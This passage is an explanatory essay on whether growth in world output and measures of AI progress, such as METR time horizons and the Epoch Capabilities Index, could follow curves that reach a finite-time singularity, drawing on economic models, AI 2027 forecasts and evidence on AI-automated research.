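US income per person has grown steadily at about 1.7% a year since 1820 while population growth slowed, so growth in total US output fell from roughly 4.6% a year in the 1820s to about 2.4% in the 2010s. Income per person in other leading economies has also grown at roughly constant rates for most of the period since 1900. Garfinkel thinks the world's growth rate most likely stopped rising around the mid-twentieth century.

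There are two ways to reconcile long-run acceleration with recent steady growth. The feedback may have been real but ended when rising incomes stopped leading people to have more children. This would still explain the past, but it would remove the reason to extend the curve. Alternatively, Roodman suggests that steady growth may be only a pause of a century or so.

How much recent decades count as evidence depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Christiano argues that growth tends to accelerate once every few doublings, so thousands of slow years in antiquity count for little. By the same argument, recent decades count for a lot, because world output has doubled about 2.7 times since 1970, about as many times as world population doubled between 10,000 and 2000 BC on Kremer's figures. Growth has slowed since 1970, and Christiano accepts that this should raise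 the estimated chance of stagnation.

The jump reading predicts steady growth within an era, so it fits the leading economies more easily. It doesn't explain why their growth rate should be 1.7%, and both of Hanson's versions overestimate the world's recent growth. A steady century doesn't rule out another jump, because growth was also slow for thousands of years before industry. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps, taken alone, would make another jump more likely than not, though the probability depends on one's starting assumptions. Two jumps are too few to estimate when the next would come.

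## Could automated research bring accelerating growth back?

Falling birth rates broke the loop in which more people had more ideas and better technology supported more people. Machines that can do research could restore it, because companies can build more of them as output rises, regardless of birth rates.

In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson thought it plausible that AI could bring explosive growth within the century if it could widely replace human labour. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and agreed that it was plausible, but they were not highly confident because of regulation and tasks that are hard to automate.

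### When research feeds on itself

Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research that people and machines do:

dA/dt = c·L^p·A^q

This is Jones's equation with different letters, where p is the effect of extra research, q is the effect of existing knowledge, and c is a constant. If researchers duplicate each other's work, p is below 1.

With L fixed, the growth rate of technology rises only if q is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of q well below 1 for industries from agriculture to semiconductors. People have therefore had to do more and more research to keep technology growing at a steady rate.

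Suppose instead that machines do the research, and that better technology provides proportionally more of it, so that L = k·A. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = c·k^p·A^(p+q)

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B = p + q − 1, so technology reaches infinity in finite time if p + q is above 1. For q below 1, that is the same as:

r = p/(1 − q) > 1

The returns to research, written r, measure how many times technology doubles for each doubling of research input, when that input grows at a steady rate. If r is 1.2, one doubling of research input produces 1.2 doublings of technology, which provide 1.2 doublings of research input, and growth speeds up. If r is 0.8, each round is smaller than the last and growth slows.

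The value of r determines whether a singularity occurs, but not when. If one occurs, it comes 1/[(p + q − 1)·g] after the loop closes, where g is the growth rate of technology at that moment. The table sets g to a threefold improvement per year, roughly the rate at which algorithms for training AI have improved.

| p | q | r | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
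| 0.12 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 46 |

Growth could also look explosive for a while with r below 1. If p = 0.4 and q = 0.5, for example, r is 0.8, but technology would still improve a thousandfold in about nine years, and its growth rate would only halve over that time.

Research input may also grow faster or slower than technology. If it grows m times as fast, the condition becomes m·r > 1.

### Two kinds of explosion

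Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Only Type II is a finite-time singularity. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, add that in standard models AI can also raise the growth rate permanently without acceleration, or even lower it.

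Automating the production of goods leads to Type I. If machines can do every task, output is proportional to capital, so Y = A·K, where K is capital and A is the level of technology. Output then grows at the growth rate of A, plus the share of output saved times A, minus depreciation. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year, people save 20% of output, machines lose 5% of their value a year, and A starts at 0.35. Growth is 4% a year at first, 11% after 35 years and 25% after 70.

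Automating research leads to Type II growth, even if people still make all the goods. Aghion and colleagues use the equation dA/dt = K·A^q, in which machines do all the research. Because p is 1 and capital can keep pace with technology, any q above zero produces a singularity.

Full automation isn't always necessary. Suppose machines do a share α of the tasks in making goods and a share β of the tasks in research, while the number of workers and human researchers stays fixed. If a 1% improvement in technology raises output by σ%, a singularity occurs when:

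[σ/(1 − α)]·[β/(1 − q)] > 1

The left-hand bracket is m, because capital grows σ/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. The other bracket is r, with β in place of p because only the machines' part of the research effort can keep growing. If α, β and q are all one half, σ only has to exceed one half for a singularity to occur. Jones has since flagged a faulty step in the published proof, and Philip Trammell has supplied a correct one.

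### The tasks that machines can't do

The partial-automation result depends on how easily one task can make up for another. Aghion and colleagues think it more natural to assume that tasks are complements, so that output depends heavily on whichever tasks people do worst.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5, and machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost. Workers move into the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. Output rises 100-fold and then stops rising. Automating half of the tasks would raise output only fourfold.

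The remaining human tasks therefore keep output finite, but a 100-fold rise would roughly match the growth in world output since 1820. If machines took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output could keep growing at a steady rate. In one simulation of this kind, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income in the long run.

Aghion and colleagues calculate that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. Jones makes the same point about transistors in *AI and Our Economic Future*, but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

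Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, replies that total growth can stay slow while AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards. This is a good reason not to judge AI by total growth alone, but it doesn't support the case for a singularity in output.

Aghion and colleagues also describe a problem with incentives. If each invention still needs some human work, and a better invention replaces it almost at once, nobody would profit from doing that work, so research would slow down.

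### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of one in US data. He used a model in which computers and software improve by 10% a year and can replace labour fairly easily (an elasticity of 1.25). In this model, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. The explosion is Type I, but to date it Nordhaus counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

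He tested six signs, and a journal version of the study followed in 2021:

| Sign | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 | None |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | None |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | None |
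| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | None |

The date of 2100 comes from extending a linear trend. Capital's share was about 40% in 2015 and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2100, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in Nordhaus's simulation.

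He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose prices fall fastest, which would raise total growth. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, they had shifted slightly the other way, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus's evidence that no singularity was under way is good, but his projected dates for one are much weaker. A straight-line projection can't capture an acceleration, and growth in his own simulation changes slowly for decades before it takes off. He also studied machines replacing workers in production, whereas a loop of automated research inside a few AI companies could run for years before it changed capital's share of US income.

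### The same signs in 2026

Nordhaus's 2021 conclusion was that the singularity is "not near". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps the test up to date with 12 indicators, three of them his. The July 2026 update found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present":

- **Strong evidence (2):** capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business capital.
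- **Mild evidence (4):** real interest rates, electricity generation, and two measures of the importance of computers and software.
- **Neutral (6):** among others, growth in output, in output per hour and in total factor productivity, which is the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

The two results rated strong are weaker evidence than that label suggests, because the lab compares recent figures with each indicator's fitted level in 2010. An upward trend that began before modern AI and continued can therefore count as strong evidence, and both strong indicators have such trends. The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because growth driven by machines might eventually lower that ratio instead of raising it.

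Whether AI has begun to raise productivity is disputed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 marked the start of the payoff from AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, attributes the recent gains mainly to falling hours of work, as in 2009, whereas rising output led the boom of the 1990s. Falling hours can raise productivity for a while, but a singularity requires output itself to accelerate.

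Workers have not clearly lost income to AI either. Haver Analytics examined labour's share of business income up to early 2026 and concluded that the dramatic fall many people expect "hasn't happened yet". Its measure leaves out taxes such as customs duties, which have risen sharply and would otherwise make labour's share look smaller.

Less than two weeks after the tracker's July update, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), warning that AI could cause a larger and much faster transformation than the Industrial Revolution. This doesn't contradict the tracker, because the warning is about much more powerful AI than companies now use.

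### Is the loop strong enough now?

The most direct evidence would come from AI research, where AI systems already help to improve AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and eight colleagues asked whether "self-sustaining acceleration" is possible, meaning that AI progress accelerates without any growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee it, since the returns to research might be too low.

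In their main calculation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, and the product has to be above 1:

1. The returns to research, r. They put this at about 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the amount of research input have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The effect of better algorithms on AI capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points, which gives a value of 6.5.
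3. The effect of one more index point on total research effort, which nobody has measured well.

The third number must therefore be above 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15%. To estimate its actual value, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the baseline. Anthropic released this AI model in February 2025, when measured gains from AI coding tools were not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers report that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point.

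Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overstate such gains, and human work is only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing AI models. On that basis, a fourfold gain for the staff raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. If research input triples every year, they imply these thresholds:

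| Yearly improvement in algorithms | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the loop would already sustain itself if the engineers' reports were accurate and applied to all research effort, but with the 3% figure it wouldn't on any of these estimates. Faster growth in research input also means a lower r, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

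An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average about 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

A separate calculation suggests that running AI systems would have to take up between half and all of research spending for a one-point rise in the index to increase total research effort by 15%. According to figures from a 2023 study, a one-point rise is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI labour of the old quality. The effect on total effort is that percentage times the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. The figures are old, and no company publishes its share.

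Passing the threshold might produce only a short burst of accelerating growth. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but not at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

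*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this idea on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. METR roughly estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had made only small contributions.

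Money can strengthen the loop, because better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which train better AI. Progress could then accelerate even if better algorithms alone weren't enough to speed it up. The total stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. But AI companies have so far paid for much of their spending with investors' money, so the growth in chips depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn.

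### Harder ideas, energy, experiments and demand

Roodman's estimate for the United States, a q of about −3, implies that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and gives an r of only 0.25 if p is 1. Research input would then have to grow more than four times as fast as technology to produce a singularity. In the partly automated economy of Aghion and colleagues, with fully automated research and σ = 1, this happens once machines do more than three-quarters of the tasks in making goods. This again assumes that tasks can easily replace each other.

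The effect of automating research also depends on why new ideas are getting harder to find. If the cause is that people need ever longer to learn existing knowledge, AI may avoid the problem, since it can absorb far more knowledge than one person. If the best discoveries are running out, faster research won't create more of them.

**Energy.** Every process needs some energy, which could limit growth. Nordhaus replies that the energy needed per unit of output can fall as fast as output grows. He notes that a modern desktop uses about 10^13 times less energy per calculation than the early computer ENIAC. But computing is exceptional. Power stations have improved only modestly, and physics limits how much further they can go, as Aghion and colleagues point out.

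Opposition to new data centres may slow AI before any physical limit does. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*.

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and they might spend most of their time waiting for results. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

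Better algorithms should reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would ease the shortage. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in a 2025 study that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, progress would slow without more chips, however many AI researchers there were.

Outside computing, new drugs and materials need tests that take time. Aghion and colleagues show that an explosion in machine intelligence makes output explode only if it also brings rapid improvement in physical work. In their model, if physical productivity has a fixed ceiling, intelligence can become infinite while output stays finite.

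If machines replace workers, there may be too few customers for what the machines make. Most growth models rule this out by assuming that everything people don't consume goes into new machines. In Nordhaus's simulation, workers get a shrinking share of output, but their wages still grow faster and faster. The economist John Maynard Keynes expected in 1930 that people would eventually have nearly all they wanted, but Nordhaus sees no sign of that.

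Slow adoption is the more immediate problem. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If they are right, the money for ever more chips will have to come from a few heavy users or from investors willing to wait for returns.

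## Do measures of AI progress follow a curve that reaches infinity?

If AI begins to speed up its own development, the effect should appear in tests of AI systems before it appears in economic output or wages. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR gives AI models software tasks and compares the results with how long people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

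In METR's original data, AI time horizons doubled about every seven months, which is exponential growth. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, and that assumption puts a singularity into the forecast.

### Doublings that get shorter

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, ten times as long as the first.

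If H0 is the horizon at the start and t is the time in months, the horizon is:

H = H0·(1 − t/40)^(−6.6)

This is the hyperbolic solution with a scale exponent B of about 0.15, because each doubling takes a tenth of the time left. The table starts from a horizon of one hour.

| Month | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 415 hours |
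| 36 | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | infinite |

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used this curve to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, which puts the singularity in December 2028. Lifland gave the shrinking doublings a probability of 45% and Jurkovic gave them 40%. Both gave most of the remaining probability to doublings of constant length, but they assumed in every case that AI would speed up research.

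The singularity affects the forecast even though a superhuman coder needs only a finite horizon. Lifland put the necessary horizon at 10 years of work and Jurkovic at 1.5 months, an 80-fold difference. That difference would shift the forecast by more than two years if every doubling of the horizon took the same time, but the shift is less than eight months when each doubling takes less time than the last.

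### Why expect such a curve?

The main argument is that an AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must reach infinity by that date. METR made this point in its original paper, and the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* relies on it heavily.

One reader of the project's blog, a physicist, called superexponential trends "unphysical". That objection is weak here, because a horizon can become infinite without infinite ability. METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

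log-odds = a − b·log2(minutes)

The 50% horizon is then 2^(a/b) minutes. If a = 6, the horizon is 64 minutes when b = 1, about 68 hours when b = 0.5, and about 140 working years when b = 0.25. At b = 0 it is infinite, but this only means that the model succeeds on long tasks as often as on one-minute tasks.

But the argument doesn't establish when the horizon becomes infinite, or whether the trend departs from an exponential long before then. The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could conceivably stay close to exponential until shortly before that point. The horizon would stay finite if the success rate kept falling with task length, however slowly, and eventually dropped below 80%. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether horizons would ever be infinite.

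The other argument is that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do might come more easily as tasks get longer, because the skills needed become more general. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning and correcting mistakes, which are useful for many tasks at once. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied that AI models learn from examples, and that there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

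Neither argument gives a figure of 10%. Lifland later estimated how much easier longer doublings are, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and comparing weeks with years implied 30% less. If the first doubling takes four months, the singularity would be 57 months away at 7% and 13 months away at 30%. The project chose a central value of 8%, which gives 50 months.

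### Objections from a physicist

The singularity date given by the formula does not depend on the starting horizon. titotal pointed out that the forecast would therefore give the same date even if AI models could do only tasks lasting a nanosecond. A Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the project's simulation, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

The AI Futures Project answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the models already are. This is right, because a quantity growing along a hyperbola takes longer to double when it is smaller. With the forecast's own values, a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years to double, and the singularity would be more than 160 years away.

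The objection to the evidence is much stronger. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the shrinking-doublings curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before, and the other accelerates without reaching a singularity. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. This seems to be the closest thing to a published test of a hyperbola on AI data, and it couldn't distinguish between the two curves. The fits to population and share prices had the same problem.

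The project accepted several corrections. Fixing one bug moved its median forecast date for a superhuman coder by nine months, and all the corrections and improvements together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler of two models. But the project kept the curve that reaches infinity, and said it should have given that curve a weight of more than 45%.

The choice of curve can shift the forecast by several years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the first forecast in December 2025. It makes the doublings depend on computing power and better algorithms rather than on the date, so slower growth in either would postpone the singularity. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that a constant doubling time would delay full automation of coding by about five years, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

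### Has the doubling time kept falling?

In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on more tasks. The 50% horizon had doubled every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The doubling time appears to be shrinking, but other patterns would also produce these figures.

One explanation is that growth changed to a faster but constant rate. In 2024 AI companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kokotajlo leaned towards this explanation in December 2025, partly because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time. He expected growth to slow again, since companies can't keep multiplying this spending once it takes up most of their training budget. He thought the speed-up could plausibly be the "ominous uptick" before horizons shoot to infinity, but that this was not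 likely.

The measuring scale could also cause a bend in the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Models therefore pass through that range quickly, and a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The leading models crossed most of that range in 2024, when the doubling time seemed to drop. The horizon grew from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days or so. It then reached 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 113 days. Growth may therefore have slowed once models left the easy range, but METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which puts the doubling time anywhere between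 76 and 182 days.

Changing the tasks also changed the bend in the curve. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89 days without any new AI progress.

A true hyperbola makes a stricter prediction, because its doubling time has to keep falling. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time gets a month shorter every ten months. *AI 2027* started with a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025, so its curve implies about 3.2 months in April 2026 and 2.5 in November. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Both had previously used 5.5, so progress had been faster than they expected, but their new estimates fit a steady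 fast rate better than *AI 2027*'s curve. They differ from the curve by only about a month, which is within the error of such estimates.

The overall speed of the trend is more certain than its shape. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A remaining problem is that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could hide a bend in the trend.

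### Two indexes that disagree

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers another test because it doesn't depend on human working time. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles it using a statistical model that gives each AI system an ability score and each question a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer. Each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success on a given question by a fixed factor, so steady gains correspond to exponential growth in those odds. A singularity would require the yearly gain in the index to rise without limit.

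According to Epoch's figures, the index began rising faster around April 2024 and has gained a steady 14 to 15 points a year since. If it were heading for a singularity in December 2028, its yearly gain would have almost doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, which did not happen. This is good evidence against a general hyperbola in AI ability, but it doesn't contradict the AI Futures Project's view. The project expects a built-in singularity only in time horizons, because only they compare AI with people at every task length.

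METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, until the end of October 2026, with access to results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but with great uncertainty.

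It is harder to tell whether this is a step or a continuing acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Two straight lines with a kink between them mean faster exponential growth, not a singularity. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

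A hyperbola can be fitted to METR's two slopes, but any increase in slope would give a date for a singularity, whether or not the curve is a hyperbola. On an index of this kind, the slope of a hyperbola is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. The middles of METR's two periods are about 15 months apart, so if the slope doubled between them, half the time left in December 2024 had passed by April 2026, and the singularity would come in mid-2027. If the slope rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3, which is METR's range, the singularity could come anywhere from November 2026 to mid-2030.

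METR's figure also has weaknesses. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The figure doesn't contradict Epoch's steady trend, which follows the best public models from all companies, because one company can speed up while the frontier as a whole does not.

### Near the top of the test

The last part of the curve would best distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential, but the tests are weakest there. METR's January task set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

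A test's ceiling can distort the curve of progress in either direction. A percentage score levels off as it approaches 100%, so accelerating ability can look like a slowdown. A time horizon can be inflated instead, because if a model solves every task in the set, the data don't show where it would start to fail, and the fitted horizon can be arbitrarily long. An apparent singularity could then mean only that METR had run out of hard tasks. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and to test on people. Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up by 2027, just when it mattered whether horizons were growing steadily or heading towards infinity.

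METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgement. In one task, AI models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful.

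The trend is also slower on everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implies. The data cover only four months at one company, but the tasks are closer to the work that would have to speed up for research to accelerate itself. A time horizon measured on tasks that a computer can check could become infinite while people still had to decide what to research.
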